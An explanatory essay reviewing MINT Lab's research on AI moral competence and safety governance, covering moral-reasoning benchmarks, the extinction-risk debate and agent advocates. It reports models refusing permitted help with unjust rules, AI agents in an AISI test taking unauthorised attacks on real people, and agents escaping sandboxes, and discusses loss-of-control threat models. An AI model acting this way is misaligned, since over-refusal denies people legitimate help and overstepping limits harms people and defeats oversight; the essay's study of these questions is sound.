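*MoReBench* (2025) is a more ambitious test, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for assessing models' analyses of 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight, and those describing things a good analysis would avoid have negative weights. A judging model checks which criteria an analysis meets. Leading models' analyses scored between about 60% and 75%. In their reasoning traces, the models were best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at explaining how competing considerations bear on one another.

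In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) objected that nobody knew how good a score of 70% was, because the experts had written criteria while the models had written analyses. They gave models the experts' task of writing criteria and measured how much of the experts' content appeared in the models' criteria. The results below are for five of the seven models on 100 cases.

| Model | Score for its analysis | Share of experts' criteria that its own criteria covered |
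|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The two Llama models did almost as well as the others at writing criteria, though they are far smaller and weaker. Either this part of moral reasoning is easy or the test is poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. A long list of generic points might also earn a high score. In a comparison of 100 cases, the models' lists contained more than twice as many unmatched points as the experts' lists, and over two-fifths of those concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an analysis suggests actionable steps.

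Zhu and Lazar also argued that many of the experts' criteria were too specific, contrary to the benchmark's own instructions. They had two models revise the criteria, which changed 44% of them, and the average score for analyses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, then scored 89.0%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2%. The revision probably removed some unfair wording, but it may also have made the test easier, because some of the experts' criteria required an analysis to mention a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning, which is much of what it means to weigh reasons.

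A small check within *MoReBench* provides better support for Zhu and Lazar's complaint. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for each of 30 cases, and the high-quality analyses averaged 0.53 to 0.55. If these scores follow the benchmark's printed formula, which runs from −1 to 1, the experts earned about 77 out of 100, just above the best models. If the scores are ordinary proportions, the experts did worse than the models, and on either reading 70% is a respectable score.

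Lazar concludes that local competence, at least for written cases, is "either solved or solvable". The study supports the narrower claim that models can name most of the considerations that experts would name. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method does not test whether a model's recommendation follows from its argument.

### Rules that do not deserve obedience

Competence also includes recognising when a rule does not have to be obeyed. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) generated 1,290 requests for help with breaking rules, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. In most requests, the rule was unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, was made by a body with no authority to make it, or called for an exception. The rest were control cases, in which the rule was fair and a model should refuse. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations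 from seven model families.

Models refused 75.4% of the requests about bad rules and roughly 96% of the control requests. The GPT-5.4 models were the strictest, refusing 89% to 92% of the requests about bad rules. Grok-4 refused only 42% of these, but it also helped with a third of the control requests, so it was more permissive without being more discerning. Claude and Gemini distinguished best between good and bad rules, although no model often helped with the requests about bad rules while rarely helping with the control requests.

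The headline figure counts as a "refusal" any reply that leaves the user unable to do what they asked, even if it offers sympathy and a sensible legal route. An automated check also flagged 57% of the bad-rule cases as requiring potentially dangerous knowledge, for example about cybersecurity or fraud, although Lazar later wrote that the cases involved no prospect of harm. In the cases that were not flagged, models refused 59.6% of the time, which is probably the fairer estimate. That rate is still high, given that the researchers had screened out cases in which the injustice was debatable.

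In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then declined to help anyway. That share is probably too high, because the judging model found such discussion in replies more often than human reviewers did. Even so, some of the models appear to have the relevant understanding but not act on it. Lazar blames the training that follows a model's initial learning from text and, in OpenAI's case, also the company's written specification for model behaviour. The experiment did not vary training, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

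These refusals matter for a sociotechnical view of safety because a model that advises millions of people also enforces the rules of the institutions they deal with. A landlord who wrote an unlawful clause once had to rely on tenants' ignorance or pay someone to enforce it, and tenants could find advice about similar clauses on internet forums. If tenants ask a chatbot instead and it tells them to comply, it enforces the clause for the landlord for free. Pattison and colleagues add that the forums may stop growing as people move to private conversations, which would make them less useful to tenants. A test that counted only harmful answers would record these refusals as safe.

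Training models to help more often is not always the right fix. A model usually has only the user's account of an injustice, which the user could easily have invented. A developer that trains a model to decide which rules deserve obedience also gains influence over which laws and contracts people follow. A more competent model would make fewer mistakes about rules, but by the lab's own argument about authority, its developer would still need some right to exercise that influence.

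### Whether a model's values fit together

An agent could give answers that are each reasonable and still be impossible to predict. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better version of the same outcome than the one before. A model chooses between a statement from the ladder and an unrelated comparison statement 20 times for each pairing, with the order reversed in half the trials. If its values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it.

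In an invented ladder, a new arthritis drug barely dulls the pain at step 1 and ends it at step 7. The comparison statement is that a city opens a large public library.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model chose the drug, out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Win rate | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% |

The drug is better at step 5 than at step 4, but the model chooses it less often, so the curve fails. Ten wins at step 5 would have been enough to pass, because win rates may stay level as long as they never fall.

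Each model produces 3,000 such curves, one for every pairing of a ladder with one of 30 comparison statements, and its score is the percentage that pass. Lazar's essay mistakenly describes the score as the percentage that fail. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only on its initial text data, scored 10.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on scored highest, at 80.1%, and the average over 16 configurations was 59.5%. Larger models did not reliably score higher, since GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score.

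When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so confusion about the ladders does not explain the failures. The score is still a crude measure of coherence, because it treats a dip of one choice in 20 like a complete reversal and passes a model that prefers the library at every step. Such a model may value libraries more, but its flat curve reveals little about whether it responds to improvements in the drug. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average. A separate statistical test found a rising trend in only 58% of its curves with reasoning on, compared with 87% for the base model. The gap between 10% and 80% therefore probably exaggerates the difference in coherence.

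Lazar suspects that models are coherent on subjects close to their post-training and revert to the base model's jumbled preferences on others. The scores do vary by subject, with low ones for religion (one ladder) and personal freedom (three ladders) and high ones for life and species (four ladders). With so few ladders, the pattern is a reason to run a larger test but only weak evidence for his suspicion.

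### From good answers to safe conduct

Written cases leave out much of the work that an agent has to do. Kilov and colleagues list ways such cases highlight the moral features in advance, by cutting background clutter, using verbs like "steal", and ending with a question that makes the dilemma obvious. The haulage agent would get no such help, and might have to find the driver's remark about sleep in a month of emails while looking for something else. Lazar has proposed testing models on real agents' logs in which something morally important happened. The lab has also labelled 190 video clips to study the same skill with images.

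A model might notice every moral reason and still not act on it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a related "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. An incident in July 2026 gives the worry some force. During a routine cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Yet telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

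The incident shows that a good answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the middle of a task, though one case under permissive conditions does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. The institute's security team caught the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Detecting such transfers requires no moral judgement, but people then had to judge what the agents had done. The case is therefore only a partial exception to Lazar's claim that safeguards need normative judgement, but it supports keeping simple controls alongside more sophisticated ones.

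Lazar accepts that an agent can understand moral reasons without acting on them, but he thinks coherence may solve this problem. An agent whose dispositions cohere with its understanding would act on what it knows, and one with a coherent moral outlook would continue to do so in situations unlike its training. He admits that working on analytical competence first is a bet that might prove wrong, since people who want to behave better do not usually start with advanced study of moral philosophy.

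The ladders cannot yet show whether the bet is correct. They measure whether a model's stated preferences agree with one another, and Lazar says he does not expect them to predict real choices. A model that consistently valued finishing its task above everything else could be perfectly coherent and very dangerous. The lab plans to study the gap between knowing and doing next, and proposes simulations in which agents must be coherent to cooperate with others. A more direct test would train a model to be more coherent, put it back into a scenario like the institute's, and measure whether it attacked less often.

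## Between AI ethics and existential safety

In November 2023, MINT Lab co-hosted a workshop at Stanford that brought together researchers from AI safety and from the field of fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). FATE researchers mostly examine harms that automated systems already cause, such as wrongly cutting off welfare payments. Many AI safety researchers fear that far more capable systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and work on those dangers is often called existential safety.

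Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, opened the workshop by describing the AI safety community. As Valenzuela and Harding report, Ahmed stressed its ties to effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and the rationalists (an online community devoted to clearer reasoning). Members share their work on forums such as LessWrong, and sympathetic organisations advise newcomers on careers. Members' forecasts of AI progress also bring in recruits, especially when progress is faster than predicted. Much of the community's research comes from AI companies or from non-profits that effective altruists fund. Large prizes attract outsiders, though Ahmed thought the prizes mattered less.

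Ahmed suggested that FATE researchers could learn from this organisation. Valenzuela and Harding add that such a homogeneous community may shut out other voices, and audience members pointed out that neither field is uniform. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford raised a concern more familiar in FATE, arguing that a few powerful companies and states can rely on cheap labour from the Global South while people there have little say over what counts as a risk.

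The lab's funding and appointments span AI ethics and existential safety. Stone reports in *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research* that the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund gave US$480,000 for work on the direct risks of AI systems that operate without immediate human supervision. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Lazar's first AI project, on moral skill, in 2019, and the Australian Research Council gave him a four-year fellowship from 2022. According to his CV on the MINT Lab site, he held a one-day-a-week visiting appointment at Google DeepMind. He also advised the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on the risks that advanced AI poses to democracy.

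### The 2023 argument about extinction

Six months before the workshop, Lazar had argued publicly against making extinction a priority. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. (Jeremy Howard is a machine-learning researcher.)

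They argued that people are the nearer danger, because a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely than a rogue AI to cause the same harm, and would do so much earlier. Defenders of the statement answered that they already counted malicious people among the possible causes of extinction. Events have since weakened the claim about timing. By September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) had counted three major incidents in which agents got out of the software "sandboxes" meant to contain them. Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human. But agents are already taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, and human misuse has not come first by a wide margin. Part of the 2023 claim still holds, because people's choices matter in such cases, as they did in the set-up of the AISI test.

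Lazar and colleagues also distrusted the company leaders who signed, because these leaders were best placed to gain wealth and power through AI. They argued that the rules the leaders wanted for future rogue systems would further entrench the leaders' position. Defenders pointed to signatories with little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton had given up a lucrative job at Google to speak out, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on the subject.

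That answers a charge of bad faith, but a rule proposed in good faith can still protect incumbents. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on outside evaluators, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would have to close. A legislature could exempt small developers, but a developer would lose the exemption just as it began to catch up with the leaders. Suspicion about developers' motives also persists. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that government should be able to block dangerous deployments, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance.

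The essay argued that harms from existing systems were more urgent because they were already happening, whereas Lazar and colleagues guessed that most signatories expected runaway AI to need a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. The signatories' defenders replied that several leading figures expected human-level AI within a decade or two, and that preparation might take that long. They added that a society can recover from inequality but not from extinction. This is a strong point about extinction, but it does not make every other harm secondary, since a tyranny with AI surveillance might also be very hard to reverse.

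Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that thing is. Benthall agrees with the many critics who say that mundane losses are far likelier, but likelihood is only one factor in risk. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, more than a system that is certain to kill 50,000. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected deaths fall to 800, far fewer than 50,000. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to choose between these two estimates.

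Lazar no longer relies on the claim that a breakthrough is distant. In his September 2026 slides, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, he calls AI that behaves like a general intelligence "very close" and says that anyone shown today's coding agents in 2022 would have called them AGI. He thinks fully independent superintelligence may need new designs, but he would not bet against it. The argument from timing has therefore mostly failed. A related argument, that people who won't deal with present harms have little reason to trust themselves with larger ones, has held up better. Some of the industry's critics now fear both present and larger harms. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

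Lazar and colleagues asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for creating godlike AI. They also argued that any signatories who led AI companies and believed that systems that would soon exist could kill everyone should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Defenders replied that a company that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful rival, so stopping would take international coordination, perhaps through something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

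Companies can slow down a little by themselves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests how little one company can delay on its own. The reply about coordination therefore answers the charge that the signatories were hypocrites, but it strengthens the demand for a public decision. If companies cannot stop on their own, governments have to decide, and voters have a claim to be heard. This demand has aged better than anything else in the 2023 essay, and Lazar's slides still list "ought we build it at all?" as the first big question for governance.

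### How Lazar's view of catastrophe changed

In April 2024 Lazar lectured on catastrophic risk twice, in the *Scholl Lecture* at Purdue University and then in Hong Kong. He still put existing systems first but gave a different reason. *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?* (2024) argues that they deserve priority because people have to understand a technology before they can reduce its risks at a reasonable cost, not because more is at stake. For hypothetical systems, he recommended resilient institutions and research communities that can adapt as knowledge grows. This reason for waiting no longer applies once people can study the dangerous technology, so his later change of emphasis is less of a reversal than it looks.

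Dubber and Lazar (2025) next set out a concrete scenario in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, which warns about autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely, as something a future superintelligence might bring about, while military ethicists concentrate on armed robots. A robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself. States also have a motive to aim such agents at power, water and fuel supplies, because threatening widespread damage is a powerful means of coercion.

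They propose three kinds of countermeasures. To limit proliferation, governments should guard against leaks and refuse to give such agents to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the dangers before publishing relevant models or code. Defenders should develop systems that detect unusual behaviour in infrastructure networks, and decoys that lure an agent somewhere defenders can study and contain it. Operators should segment their networks, keep manual controls and store important records offline.

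Dubber and Lazar had no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, so they were arguing that the danger is plausible, not reporting a finding. Much of the advice is ordinary cybersecurity that operators have neglected because it costs money, and it would also help against human attackers. The scenario also undermines the 2023 essay's choice between rogue humans and rogue AI, because a government builds a weapon on purpose and then loses control of it.

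By September 2026 Lazar was telling audiences that AGI "might kill us all" and that they should not play this down because it sounds like science fiction. He also rejected the idea that AI is intrinsically a "normal technology", his former co-authors Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase for their own view, although he agreed that social and human factors will help determine its effects. Yet he devotes most of the same slides to what happens if AGI doesn't kill everyone. He thinks preventing extinction through governance is mostly a matter of implementation and political will, "totally feasible" but likely to go wrong, and not very interesting for a philosopher. Technical alignment interests him much more. A research group may choose its problems this way, but doing so neglects governance, where Lazar himself thinks failure is likely.

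### Safety and the concentration of power

Lazar is interested in a dilemma about governing AI. The risks of powerful AI give people a reason to centralise authority over it. Doing so might avoid the worst outcomes but acutely damage liberal democracy, whose institutions MINT Lab describes as already in "freefall".

There is pressure to centralise AI development because one failure anywhere may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 50 developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing one, the chance that at least one of them does is about 39%. With three developers it is about 3%, and officials can watch three companies far more closely than 50. But this calculation leaves out the risk that one of the three, or the government that supervises them, uses its position to dominate everyone else, and that risk grows as the number of developers falls.

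David Krueger, an AI researcher who works on existential safety, described much the same trap in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), a talk he gave a few weeks after the Stanford workshop. He asked his audience to imagine that everybody woke up a thousand times smarter, or that only OpenAI's Sam Altman woke up a million times smarter. The first case roughly shows what happens if AI obeys its users, which may look a little like anarchy, while power becomes extremely concentrated if AI obeys its developer. Solving alignment would still leave a choice between these two outcomes.

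Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose a partial solution in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media, or firms trying to replace them, to control most people's AI agents. These "platform agents" would have intimate knowledge of their users but still serve the platform. An "agent advocate" would instead represent only its user, as a lawyer represents a client.

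Consider a reader who values her time at 20 cents a minute. Small publishers offer local news stories at 10 cents each. One in three is worth 25 cents to her and the others are worth nothing, but it takes her a minute to judge each one. To find one good story she would spend 60 cents' worth of time and 10 cents in cash, so she reads whatever a platform shows her for free instead. An agent advocate could read three stories, buy the good one and forget the other two in a way the publishers can verify. She would be 15 cents better off, minus the cost of running the agent.

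The rest of the proposal is there to make such deals possible:

- The agent runs on the reader's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, using an open model, so that no platform can redirect it. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support such models and affordable computing power.
- A credential, of the kind that Chan and colleagues propose, identifies the agent to the publisher.
- Open protocols let agents from different makers communicate.
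- An independent clearinghouse secures the transaction, watches for fraud and collusion, and gives the publisher a remedy if the agent secretly keeps a copy.
- Competition regulators stop platforms from blocking the agent.

A platform agent could do the same reading, but it could also favour publishers that share revenue with the platform. The reader would struggle to notice, because she would never see the stories it rejected.

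### Would decentralised agents be harder to make safe?

Kapoor and colleagues concede that a decentralised economy of agents would be "riskier". A company that runs all its agents on its own servers can correct a fault in all of them or switch them off, but nobody can do that to millions of agents on private machines. Clearinghouses could turn away any agent without an up-to-date credential, but then whoever issues credentials could exclude a citizen's agent from the economy, which would restore central authority. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would have a single function, but even a service with a single function can become impossible to avoid.

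Decentralisation has one safety advantage. A flaw or corrupt instruction at a dominant platform could affect all its users at once, whereas independent agents might fail separately. The advantage shrinks if most agents run on the same two or three open models.

Crime is a more serious problem. Kapoor and colleagues say that agent advocates, with suitable safeguards, would be a "pareto improvement" on platform agents, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose, but they admit that advocates may embolden malicious users. A pensioner who loses her savings to an agent that a platform would have shut down is worse off, which a Pareto improvement rules out. Kapoor and colleagues also call more open models an "urgent imperative", which is in tension with Dubber and Lazar's view that researchers should sometimes restrict the release of models that can hack autonomously. Both can be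 right as long as a model can be good enough to handle shopping and correspondence without being able to attack a power grid. The gap between those abilities will probably narrow as general ability improves.

Amodei's latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), puts more weight on central control. It starts from a premise close to the lab's own, that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it. Amodei outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace development at the frontier. Governments would be able to block risky training. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

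Agent advocates are no substitute for the power to block training, because loyal shopping agents would offer people little protection if a training run might produce a system that nobody can control. But the two proposals need not conflict. The power to block training would mostly concern a few very large projects, and an agent that selects news for a reader does not need such a powerful model. A government could supervise frontier models closely and leave weaker ones open.

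Today's frontier models soon become ordinary, so a fixed limit on capability would eventually cover the models that people's agents run on. A limit that rose with the frontier would let dangerous abilities become openly available after a delay. In both cases officials would have to keep revising the limit, and they could misuse that power against a developer whose agents helped citizens challenge the state. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this risk.

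Amodei's plan disperses some authority. Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, and Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. States could then add restrictions on AI, but they could not lift a federal block. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier framework, also warns against overly broad regulatory power. Amodei comes closer to the idea of agent advocates when, according to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, he proposes a right for citizens to use AI systems in their dealings with the state.

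### Objections from both communities

President Biden had just signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI when Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society attacked the idea of uniting the two fields under the label of safety. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, published the day before the Stanford workshop opened, Chen (2023) feared that such a compromise would narrow the debate to audits, standards and reporting requirements, and ignore the surveillance and the decline of worker power that make AI profitable. At the workshop, Lazar suggested that Biden's order could help ease divisions between factions.

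Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless" violence. Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence more legitimate, and that reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracy instead of challenging it. The analogy does not prove that AI policy will go the same way, but it points to a weakness in the lab's work. Credentials and clearinghouses are also administrative machinery, and they could make an economy run by agents look respectable without giving workers any more power in it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their proposal does not address job losses. Chen and the lab still want much the same thing on surveillance and platform power.

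The objection from existential safety is that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, it makes no difference whether a parliament, a company or a million users give it instructions, because it won't follow them. On this view, institutions would matter only after someone had solved the technical problem. The objection is right about a system that has already escaped control, but institutions still decide whether anyone may build such a system.

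Some existential safety researchers, including Andrew Critch, also insist that institutions matter. Krueger adds an argument about incentives, which he calls the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is of little use, so companies have no reason to release it. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable well before it becomes trustworthy. A company might then accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in return for a billion dollars, because it keeps the money while the whole world bears the risk. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths per decision, and many companies may face the same temptation.

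Krueger therefore wants more technical work that supports governance. He told his colleagues that FATE researchers had relevant expertise that hardly anyone in existential safety understood. He added that people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time, and should start preparing now.
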